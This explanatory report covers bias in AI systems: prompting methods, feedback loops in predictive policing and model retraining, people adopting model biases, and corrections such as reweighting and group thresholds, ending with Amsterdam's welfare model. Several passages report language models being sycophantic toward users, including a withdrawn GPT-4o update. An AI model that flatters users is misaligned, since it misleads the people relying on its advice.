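Lee and colleagues compared four ways of making a model think before it answers a dilemma. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced omission bias on average, as did asking it to state the relevant moral principle in one sentence before applying it to the case. The other two methods increased the bias. One had the model give a tentative answer, argue against it and then answer again, and the other had it imagine the reverse situation before answering.

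Lee and colleagues think the order explains the difference. A model that first leans towards inaction may use its later reasoning to justify that answer, while a model that starts with a principle can apply it consistently. In the deer dilemma, a principle such as "end suffering that cannot be relieved" requires a "yes" to the first wording and a "no" to the second. The two successful methods produced more consistent pairs of answers, but also more cases in which the model recommended acting under both wordings, which is the opposite error. An evaluator who counted only omission bias would have overstated the improvement.

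Dubois and colleagues found that turning the user's statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when one model rewrote the message and a second model received only the question. The hiring manager's message, for example, might become "Do older people struggle with this kind of software?" An operator can add the rewriting step to a system prompt, and users can ask a question in the first place. Rewriting "I believe" as "the user believes" helped much less than asking a question, and less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

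The rewritten question would make agreement less automatic, but it would still be about age. The manager would get more useful advice by asking which applicants can use the software and what evidence would show it. Neither Lee's nor Dubois's experiment tested that kind of change or measured whether better wording makes a model treat groups of people more equally.

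## What happens when outputs feed back into data and people?

A biased output can enter the records from which the next model learns, or change the judgement of the person who reads it. Either way it creates a feedback loop, which may increase the bias even if nobody adds new prejudice. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) distinguishes loops that act with a delay from those that act at once. For example, when a firm learns only about the applicants it interviews, its choices today affect the data for its next model. If a lender charges so much interest that a borrower defaults, the decision immediately changes the outcome the lender was trying to predict.

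### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to suggest where officers should patrol. Some of those records come from residents' calls, but others exist only because an officer was there to see the crime. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, call the second kind "discovered incidents" and study them with an urn model, a standard tool of probability theory. In the simplest version, one officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn holds one ball for each crime on record, marked with its district. Each day has three steps:

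1. The police draw a ball at random, and the officer patrols the district marked on it.
2. They put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball for that district.

Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime and start with one ball each. To keep the example short, the officer finds a crime on every visit. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Chance that the officer goes to A | District drawn | Balls afterwards (A, B) |
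|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 67% | A | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 75% | B | 3, 2 |
| 4 | 60% | A | 4, 2 |
| 5 | 67% | A | 5, 2 |

District A now has a 71% chance of the next patrol, although it has no more crime than B. If the first day's patrol had gone to B, B might well be ahead instead. New records don't correct the mistake, because an officer in one district learns nothing about the other.

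In the long run, A's share of the patrols settles at a random level, drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on how many balls each district had at the start. With one ball each, every share is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one of the districts will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. The result varies less when the starting counts are larger. In the data that Ensign and colleagues used from Oakland, California, two districts had 609 and 379 past incidents. If crime in the two were equal from then on, the first district's share of patrols would stay close to its starting value of 62%. On average, then, the loop preserves the original imbalance without enlarging it, and adding more data does not remove it.

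Even a small real difference in crime causes runaway feedback. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, a proportionate policy would send about 52% of patrols to B, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn eventually sends nearly all of them there. This can take a very long time. If the districts start with equal records and no record ever expires, A's record would have to grow more than three-billion-fold before B got 90% of the patrols. The drift is faster when the difference in crime is larger and old records expire. In a simulation with estimated drug crime in the two Oakland districts, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, the district with more crime had 57% of the total, but its share of patrols approached 100% over 1,000 days.

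The remedy is to count a discovery for less if it comes from a heavily patrolled place. When the officer finds a crime in A, the police add the ball only with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and the other way round. Let *s* be A's share of patrols, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each district. The chances of adding a ball on a given day are then

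$$P(\text{add A}) = s\,\lambda_A\,(1-s), \qquad P(\text{add B}) = (1-s)\,\lambda_B\,s$$

Both expressions contain the factors *s* and 1 − *s*, which cancel, so the ratio between them depends only on the crime rates. Suppose the districts have equal crime and A gets 70% of patrols. For every 70 discoveries in A, there will be 30 in B. The police keep 30% of the 70 and 70% of the 30, which is 21 from each. The urn therefore drifts back towards an even split.

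Calls from residents also weaken the loop, because people can report crimes even where no officer is patrolling. If calls and discoveries carry equal weight, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of the patrols in the long run, only slightly more than its 57% share of crime. But the model assumes that residents report crime, and officers discover it, at its true rate. If people in one district distrust the police and seldom call, their calls may not correct the imbalance in patrols.

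### A simulation in Oakland and a trial in Los Angeles

The Oakland data come from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which applied the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software, to police records of drug crime. Lum and Isaac estimated where drug crime actually happened by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matched the city's demographics. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

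Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm choose places to patrol for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In this first result, which involves no feedback, the algorithm reproduced a pattern in police records, much as the invented firm's model reproduced its recruiters' habits.

The simulation tested for feedback by assuming that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and adding those crimes to the next day's data. The gap between the algorithm's predictions for the targeted places and those for the rest of the city then kept growing. This shows how the loop would work, but not how strong it is in practice, because the 20% was an assumption and no police force was following the predictions.

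One objection is that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the argument applies to any records that depend on police attention or on residents' willingness to call. The extra crimes that police discover would skew even data that were representative at first, so the loop doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use either. The reply is sound, but the strength of the loop should vary with the type of crime. Officers can find more drugs by searching more people, whereas they usually hear about a burglary from the victim.

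The best field evidence concerns crimes of that second type. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial that ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the others, but the officers didn't know which had done so. The algorithm used only the times and places of reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

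Arrests by race hardly differed between the two kinds of day. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests, black people made up 66% of the black, Latino and white people arrested on the analysts' days and 67% on the algorithm's. Across the three divisions, the differences were far from statistically significant (p = 0.70). Total arrests did not increase significantly in any division either. Inside the boxes, however, they nearly doubled:

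| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Arrests increased because the algorithm picked places with more crime; arrests per crime stayed about the same or fell. There were few arrests inside the boxes, so the test for racial differences there was weak. In Southwest, black people accounted for 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. The combined test for all three divisions found no significant difference (p = 0.40), but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

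The Markup (2021) notes that PredPol's own founders conducted this research. Still, the random assignment makes it much better evidence of what happened to arrests in Los Angeles than a simulation would be. The study compared the algorithm with analysts' choices, so it shows that the algorithm didn't noticeably change the racial pattern of arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say it cannot show whether that pattern was fair. They also warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system learns from arrests or from crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

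The trial was not designed to detect a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions and presumably drew on the same crime records. If patrols on the algorithm's days had distorted those records, the distortion would have affected both sets of maps, so comparing them could not have revealed it. The findings from Oakland and Los Angeles are therefore compatible. A loop is likely where patrols create most of the data, but most of the trial's data came from other sources.

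### Models trained on the outputs of models

Developers collect much of their training data from the web, which contains more and more text and pictures made by earlier models. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this makes a bias grow. In their set-up, each round adds *m* new examples that people have labelled and *k* that the latest model has labelled, and the developer trains a new model on everything collected so far. If one training run shifts the bias by at most δ from its level in the data, then, however many rounds follow,

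$$\text{total amplification} \leq \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Suppose the hiring firm retrains its model every year, and each training run adds at most 2 percentage points to the gap between groups A and B. If recruiters decide half of the new applications and the model decides the rest, the total increase cannot exceed 4 points. If recruiters decide only a fifth, the limit is 10 points. The increase levels off because the recruiters' decisions keep pulling the data back towards the original gap. Without new human decisions, the formula sets no limit.

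The guarantee requires that δ does not grow as data accumulate and that people keep labelling as they did at the start. A recruiter who starts following the model's advice would break the second condition.

According to Taori and Hashimoto, the size of δ depends largely on how a model chooses its answers. As in the kitchen example, always giving the most likely answer exaggerates a pattern, while sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities preserves it. In a feedback loop, the next model learns from the exaggerated outputs and can exaggerate the pattern again.

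Their experiments mostly fit this account. In the results below, models had labelled or written 80% of the new data in each round.

| What the researchers tracked | Human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of people in pictures of activities linked with women | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Toxic texts, when the model sampled its words | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic texts, when it looked for the likeliest wording | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
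| Quotation marks per text, sampled | not reported | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, likeliest wording | not reported | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The pictures come from imSitu, the collection in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification after a single training run. The first model was already 20 points above the data, so the formula's upper limit on the increase was 100 points, which is too high to guarantee anything. At the same time, activities linked with men became more male.

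A loop can also make an unwanted feature rarer. The language models were less toxic than their training data from the start, and searching for the most likely wording widened that difference. The quotation marks, which the researchers counted as a sign of repetitive text, increased by more than the formula's upper limit. Taori and Hashimoto think this happened because a language model is not guaranteed to match its data when it searches for the most likely wording.

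The bias stayed nearly stable when the first error was small. In a set of pictures where half showed dogs, the share that models labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, and by 0.3 points when people labelled half of the new pictures. Accuracy improved throughout because the dataset was growing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

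In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) conclude that repeated training on model outputs can reduce accuracy, fairness and the representation of minorities in the data. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group's representation could also shrink without any synthetic text. If a model serves one group of users badly, they use it less, and the developer collects less data from them for the next version.

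### Recent experiments that disagree

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested whether a language model's gender bias grows when the model trains on its own writing. The researchers trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies, trained on them and wrote more, for five rounds. In one version, it continued a real biography from the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words). In another, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real examples. The researchers also compared a model that kept training from round to round with one that started afresh each round, so that only the text carried over.

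After each round, the model had to identify people's occupations from real biographies. For each occupation, the researchers compared how often it was right about men and about women, then combined the differences into a single gap.

| Training text | Gap at the start, in points | Highest gap afterwards | Gap in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Continued biographies, same model throughout | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
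| Continued biographies, fresh model each round | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Wholly generated biographies, same model throughout | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Wholly generated biographies, fresh model each round | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Comparison with the model trained only on human text shows that repeated training did not widen the gap by itself. For the model in the fourth row, the gap grew and then nearly returned to its starting point, but a gap can shrink because a model has become worse for everyone. By then, this model's accuracy on occupations had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on a general knowledge test was 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve.

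Proskurina and colleagues stress that bias increased before the usual signs of decline appeared. In the first round of continued biographies, the gap rose by 2.7 points while the general knowledge score barely changed. Some of the later changes look like noise. For example, in the second row of the table, the model's gap for physicians went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in successive rounds. The researchers used one small model and one kind of text, and they acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

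Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* similarly reports that GPT-2, an early language model, became more right-leaning with each cycle of training on its own versions of US political news. Overfitting, or training a model so long that it nearly memorises its data, was one of three remedies that failed. Taori and Hashimoto had used the same technique to cut the quotation marks in the last model's text from 5.7 to 0.8. A fix for one kind of drift may therefore not work for another.

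*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general tendency to amplify. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each new generation on the previous one's outputs. Another model scored each trait from 1 to 100, and an increase of at least 15 points by a late generation counted as amplification.

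When the models trained on documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification, and in most of the others the trait persisted or faded. Amplification was also sensitive to small changes in training. In one chat experiment, optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but almost vanished when it had learned from 26. Amplification usually damaged the text too, and one "lucky" model eventually produced little except emojis. A model with damaged output is less likely to spread its trait unnoticed, since few people would want to use it.

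Preference training, by contrast, reliably strengthened the traits when Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained the same model to prefer its latest answers over the original model's. The traits mostly stopped growing when each round began again from the original model. The experiment imitates a company that keeps updating a chatbot, but it makes the simplifying assumption that users always like the newest version best. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that user ratings can push a real model in an unwanted direction, though this happened in one update, not over many generations.

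These results may conflict less than they seem to. None of the seven traits was a bias between groups of people, and the 15-point threshold would exclude a moderate increase. Across the experiments, bias grew most clearly when a model gave its most likely answer to uncertain questions, or when the same model was repeatedly trained to prefer its own outputs. Bias tended to stabilize when models sampled their answers and people supplied a steady share of new data. It shrank when the first model already understated a pattern, or when a trait was too weak to persist through copying.

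### People who adopt a model's bias

New human data stabilise a feedback loop only if the people who produce them remain independent of the model. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this independence in the laboratory in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. People's judgements started with a small bias, and a model trained on those judgements had a larger one. People who then worked with the model shifted towards its bias. If the next model were trained on their new judgements, its human data would already contain some of the bias the first model had added.

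*No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model's racial bias can influence people's hiring decisions. Participants chose between job candidates after seeing a model's recommendations. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, people who worked with a moderately biased model matched its racial preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted only when the bias was extreme and obvious.

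Employers often rely on a human decision-maker to catch a model's mistakes, but a recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time will rarely have enough cases to notice a moderate preference. The hiring models in earlier sections typically had small preferences that became visible only over thousands of comparisons. People are therefore most likely to catch biases that an audit would also find easily.

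People don't always follow a biased system. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, participants could read a sycophantic chatbot's arguments and seem to have taken their slant into account. A recommendation to interview one candidate and not another gives a recruiter much less to judge. That may explain why the two experiments had different results, although they also differed in their tasks and the kind of bias.

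Marin-Llobet and colleagues go further and argue that biased outputs shape decisions, those decisions enter the next model's training data, and the bias compounds with each generation. The hiring experiments support the first step. The last is harder to reconcile with résumé tests of released models by Gao and colleagues, which found no steady growth in racial or gender bias between 2023 and 2026. However, developers also change many other things between versions, including preference training, and those changes could be hiding or outweighing a feedback loop.

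### Loops outside the laboratory

Some complete feedback loops have occurred in real products, though the clearest did not involve bias between groups. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame Google's own search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related searches to people who weren't ill. The system then counted those searches as signs of flu. Taori and Hashimoto note that Google's translation researchers worried about a similar problem and started to watermark the company's online translations to keep them out of later training data.

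For social bias, the available evidence covers only parts of the feedback loop. Nobody has shown that Rotterdam's welfare model became more biased by being trained on investigations that an earlier version had selected. Doctors corrected little of the health-cost algorithm's bias, which is evidence of how people respond to biased outputs, but it is unknown whether their decisions affected a later model.

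No published study seems to follow a bias between groups from a deployed system's outputs, through human decisions and new records, to a more biased successor. Such a study would need several versions of the system, the data behind each, and a measure the system can't influence, such as a survey of crime victims to compare with police records. Companies and police forces hold most of this material and have little reason to release it, so the lack of an observed loop is weak evidence that loops are rare.

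The European Union's AI Act classes software for recruiting staff as high-risk. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

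The rule clearly applies to a hiring model that updates itself from each new decision. It less clearly applies to a new language model trained on web pages written by an older one, because neither model has to learn anything after its release.

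## How well do corrections to data, training and outputs work?

A developer can try to correct a biased model without changing what it predicts. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model learns from that data, and post-processing, or output correction, changes the finished model's scores or decisions. The hiring firm could try any of these and still have its model predict which applicants its recruiters would have invited.

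### Changing the data or the training

The usual way to correct data is reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the firm's records cover 1,000 applicants from each group, with 500 invitations in group A and 400 in group B. A standard formula gives each combination of group *a* and decision *y* the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

which is the share of cases the combination would have if group and decision were unrelated, divided by the share it actually has. An invitation in group A then counts as 0.9 of a case and one in group B as 1.125, while rejections count as 1.1 and about 0.92. In the weighted data both groups have an invitation rate of 45%, so a model has less to gain from using schools or postcodes as clues to group membership.

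*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) tested reweighting on Adult, a widely used set of US census records for predicting income. Most measures of the gap between groups moved closer to zero across a range of cut-offs. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on people with and without the outcome, stayed about the same.

In-processing adds a penalty or a constraint to training. Training still minimises the model's errors, but it must keep some gap between groups within a limit, as in the debiasing that pymetrics applied to its hiring models. Another version trains a second model to identify people's groups from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model whenever the second is correct. Researchers also use this kind of second model, called an attacker, to measure leakage.

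Correcting the data or the training requires access to the training process, which a firm that buys its software from a vendor may not have. Correcting the outputs requires only the model's scores, the group each person belongs to and some records of how past cases turned out.

### A separate threshold for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which introduced equalized odds, proposed the best-known output correction. The correction leaves the model unchanged and sets a different cut-off for each group. Suppose the hiring firm's model gives fine-grained scores, and the month's trial shows what shares of able and of unable applicants would get interviews at each of three cut-offs.

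| Threshold | Group A, able | Group A, not able | Group B, able | Group B, not able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 40% | 80% | 20% |

If the firm uses a threshold of 0.6 for everyone, an able applicant has an 80% chance of an interview in group A and a 60% chance in group B. If it keeps 0.6 for group A and lowers the threshold to 0.5 for group B, able applicants have an 80% chance in both groups and other applicants have a 20% chance in both, which satisfies equalized odds.

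These invented numbers are unusual in that a pair of thresholds matches both error rates. When no pair does, the method has to make some decisions at random. In the simplified model from the start, where every score was 0.8 or 0.2, the firm would have to cancel about 18% of group A's interviews at random and interview a random 8% or so of the low scorers in group B. In both groups, 66% of able and 16% of unable applicants would then get interviews. For able applicants, that is a fall from 80% in group A and a rise from 63% in group B, so most of the equality comes from reducing group A's chances. The firm would also interview about 580 able applicants instead of 640, and about 185 unable ones instead of 160.

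Hardt and colleagues regard the firm's loss as an advantage of their approach, because a decision-maker that loses from poor predictions has a reason to collect better information about the group it predicts badly. They also propose a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only that able applicants have the same chance of acceptance in every group. A firm with fine-grained scores can meet it without a lottery.

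Theory supports using thresholds. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a proof that the best possible rule under demographic parity, equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates always consists of one threshold per group. For equal positive predictive value, the best rule may instead set a ceiling for a group and reject its highest scorers, which few employers would want to defend to applicants.

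A group-specific threshold also requires the firm to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. *CAFP* (2026) proposes avoiding this by querying the model twice for each person, changing only the group between queries, and averaging the results to cancel the effect of group membership. This should do little to remove the effect of schools and postcodes that correlate with group, unless they are changed too.

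### The case for correcting outputs

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) found that many earlier studies had compared threshold adjustment unfairly with more sophisticated methods. Researchers had long assumed that such a simple method must be inferior, and hundreds of papers claimed to improve on it. Cruz and Hardt tested these claims by training about 11,000 models. In the earlier comparisons, the competing methods often started from a better underlying model. They also usually reduced the gap in error rates only partly, while threshold adjustment had to close it completely.

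To make the methods comparable, Cruz and Hardt allowed each of them the same remaining gap *r*:

$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a,y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid b,y) \right| \leq r$$

Here $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model picks a person, *y* is the recorded outcome, and *a* and *b* are any two groups. The formula compares true positive rates when *y* is 1 and false positive rates when *y* is 0. If *r* is zero, the formula requires exact equalized odds.

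Differences between underlying models were harder to deal with. Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and a model trained under a fairness constraint is 80% accurate with a gap of 5 points. Neither is better on both counts. "Unprocessing" takes the constrained model's scores and chooses the group thresholds that make it most accurate, ignoring the gap. If the constrained model then reaches only 81%, the ordinary model has the better scores. Adjusting the ordinary model's thresholds until its gap is also 5 points should then give an accuracy of at least 80%.

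In their main experiments, Cruz and Hardt used 20 combinations of learning method and fairness method to train 1,000 models on each of five tasks drawn from US census data, such as predicting income or employment. For each task, they picked the single model that was most accurate after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds to every level of *r*. The adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level, within the margin of error. Adjusting thresholds took little computing time, while one popular form of constrained training took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

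Fairness methods were still useful, since one of them produced the most accurate starting model on three of the five tasks. Cruz and Hardt infer that such a method sometimes helps by producing better scores to apply thresholds to. Their result also fits an earlier theorem that thresholds are close to the best possible correction when the scores are close to the best possible predictions. Scores that good are realistic for tables of census data but less certain for images and text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test.

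All of these comparisons measured both accuracy and fairness against the recorded labels. Census records of income or job are probably accurate enough for this. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because its data have serious measurement problems, and they take no position on whether error rates should be equal. When the labels are biased, as in the invented clinic, a model can score perfectly on their test and still reproduce the bias.

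### Ways for a correction to go wrong

A correction can also widen the gap it is meant to narrow. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one widely used threshold tool to 21 combinations of model and dataset, from criminal justice, lending, health care, education and other fields. Demographic parity thresholds narrowed the gap in selection rates between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been under 5 points. In one set of farm loans, for example, the gap grew from 0.9 points to 3.1.

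Most of the failures at the high end were measurement problems. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and a gap that depends on one person's result means very little. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 records, the correction worked in 13 of the 14 cases. In the remaining case, the tool had chosen its thresholds on pupils' records that the model had nearly memorised, and the gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. When the tool chose its thresholds on fresh records, the gap fell to 0.7.

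A correction can equalise predictions across groups and still leave the disadvantaged group worse off. One model of consumer loans predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest, although their actual default rates differed by a factor of only 1.4. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but it did so by raising the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% overall to about 40% in every income group. The true rate was 20%. If a lender refused everyone the model flagged, poor borrowers would have been better off with the uncorrected version. Narla notes that the tool also switched to maximising balanced accuracy, so the fairness constraint may not be responsible for the whole increase.

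Some corrections can favour a group that is already ahead. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested six corrections on vendor-controlled early warning systems. Two of them treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. When the researchers compared people by residency, that group was already ahead, and the two corrections increased its advantage. Adjusting a single threshold for everyone had little effect on fairness.

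### What a correction costs

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that corrections caused almost no loss of accuracy in four programmes with limited places. Such a loss is the usual objection to corrections. Three of the programmes were projects with public agencies. Johnson County, Kansas, aimed to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail, San Jose, California, wanted to find dangerous housing, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find pupils likely to drop out. The fourth used public data on teachers' crowdfunding appeals.

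The researchers ranked people within each group and filled the places from the top of each list, so that the selection included the same share of every group's true cases. They then applied the same number of places per group to a later set of people, as an agency would have to do. Before the adjustment, the Johnson County models they selected had found 1.4 to 2 times as large a share of white cases as of black cases. Afterwards the two shares were about equal. In all four programmes, the share of selected people who were true cases changed by less than 1 percentage point.

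Making the selection fairer may have reduced accuracy so little because places were scarce. When a programme can take only the highest-risk people, every group has plenty of true cases just above and just below the cut-off, so swapping a few people barely changes accuracy. Rodolfa and colleagues expect a larger loss where a programme has more places or where the data predict one group's outcomes much less well. Any fault in the label also affects their measure of success. In Johnson County, a true case was someone who went back to jail, which depends on police and courts as well as on mental health.

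A study in criminal justice found a much larger loss of accuracy. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a model on the COMPAS data under demographic parity, its accuracy on the outcome variable fell from 76.0% to 52.5% for black people, a relative loss of 30.9%. For everyone else the loss was 4.5%. Under equalized odds, accuracy fell by only 6.1% for black people and rose by 1.6% for others.

They also compared the predictions for 621 black people and 623 others with later records of who had reoffended. Their counts can be used to calculate how each correction achieved its result.

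| | Demographic parity, before | Demographic parity, after | Equalized odds, before | Equalized odds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, everyone | 74% | 66% | 77% | 76% |
| Black people rated low risk | 65% | 98% | 52% | 75% |
| Others rated low risk | 87% | 99% | 78% | 90% |

The model under demographic parity treated the groups alike by rating nearly everybody low risk, much as the corrected loan model flagged borrowers of every income. The number of black people who were rated high risk but did not reoffend fell from 63 to 2, while the number who were rated low risk but did reoffend rose from 107 to 250. Equalized odds also moved many people into the low-risk category, but it hardly changed the total number of mistakes.

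Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the apparent loss of accuracy is overstated because these records show rearrest, and police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct. A model that predicts rearrest less well may predict crime just as well or better. This is a good reason to distrust the 30.9%, but it doesn't show that the corrected model predicts crime accurately, which nobody has measured. A court would also learn very little from a tool that rates 98% of people as low risk.

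The same problem affects an earlier mortgage study by Leying Zou and Khern-am-nuai, which the article summarises. A constraint cut the difference in approval rates between black and other applicants from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5, and approvals of black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and 15 points for black applicants. But the labels were lenders' past decisions, so many of the new "errors" were approvals of people whom a lender had refused. The figures don't show how many of these people would have repaid.

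### Legal limits on using group membership

Setting a different threshold for each group looks best in experiments but may be illegal in hiring. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court counted the firm's screening model as such a test, the firm could not set a threshold of 0.6 for men and 0.5 for women. Reweighting and constrained training carry less risk under this rule because the finished model can process every applicant's form in the same way, without using the applicant's group.

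Corrections may still face a legal challenge. Some lawyers think that correcting a model that only mirrors society could count as unlawful affirmative action under current Supreme Court doctrine. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that a correction should be legally safe if the model has amplified the bias, because it then removes an inequality that the system added. They also say their methods avoid classifying people by race, but this defence would not cover group-specific thresholds. The amplification argument would require a court to choose a baseline against which to measure amplification, and their evidence of amplification may partly reflect the rounding of scores into "high" and "low".

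European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems when using such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and it requires safeguards. The exception lets developers measure a disparity, but it does not by itself permit them to treat the groups differently.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

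Amsterdam tried to correct a welfare model through its training data and let outsiders examine the results. In 2019 it began designing the model, Smart Check, to select which new benefits applications to investigate, a job that caseworkers were doing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the applications with real problems and treat groups more fairly than the caseworkers did. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city consulted the firm Deloitte and its own data protection officer, among others. A council representing welfare recipients opposed the project throughout, arguing that checking everyone by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

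The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, staff first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, and another employee made the final decision on benefits.

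Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two obvious weaknesses in the training data. Labeling a case "investigation worthy" was partly a matter of opinion, so old prejudices could have shaped the labels. More than half of the training cases also had this label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, and had experts review the applications it flagged. The model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended heavily on the choice of measure.

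| Share of applicants | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against foreigners on the first three measures and against Dutch people on the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, people without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

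Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, and found the opposite pattern. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Although the model had learned from past investigations, it had replaced the caseworkers' bias with a different one, and overall it treated vulnerable groups more harshly than they did.

To correct this, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. In tests after this change, the model wrongly flagged people with Western and non-Western nationalities at almost the same rate. It also seemed about 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

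But the reweighting dealt only with nationality. The gap in the table's last row grew, the kind of conflict between fairness measures that Chouldechova's identity predicts. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that disparity widened, although the city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the average for migrants could still leave migrant women worse off.

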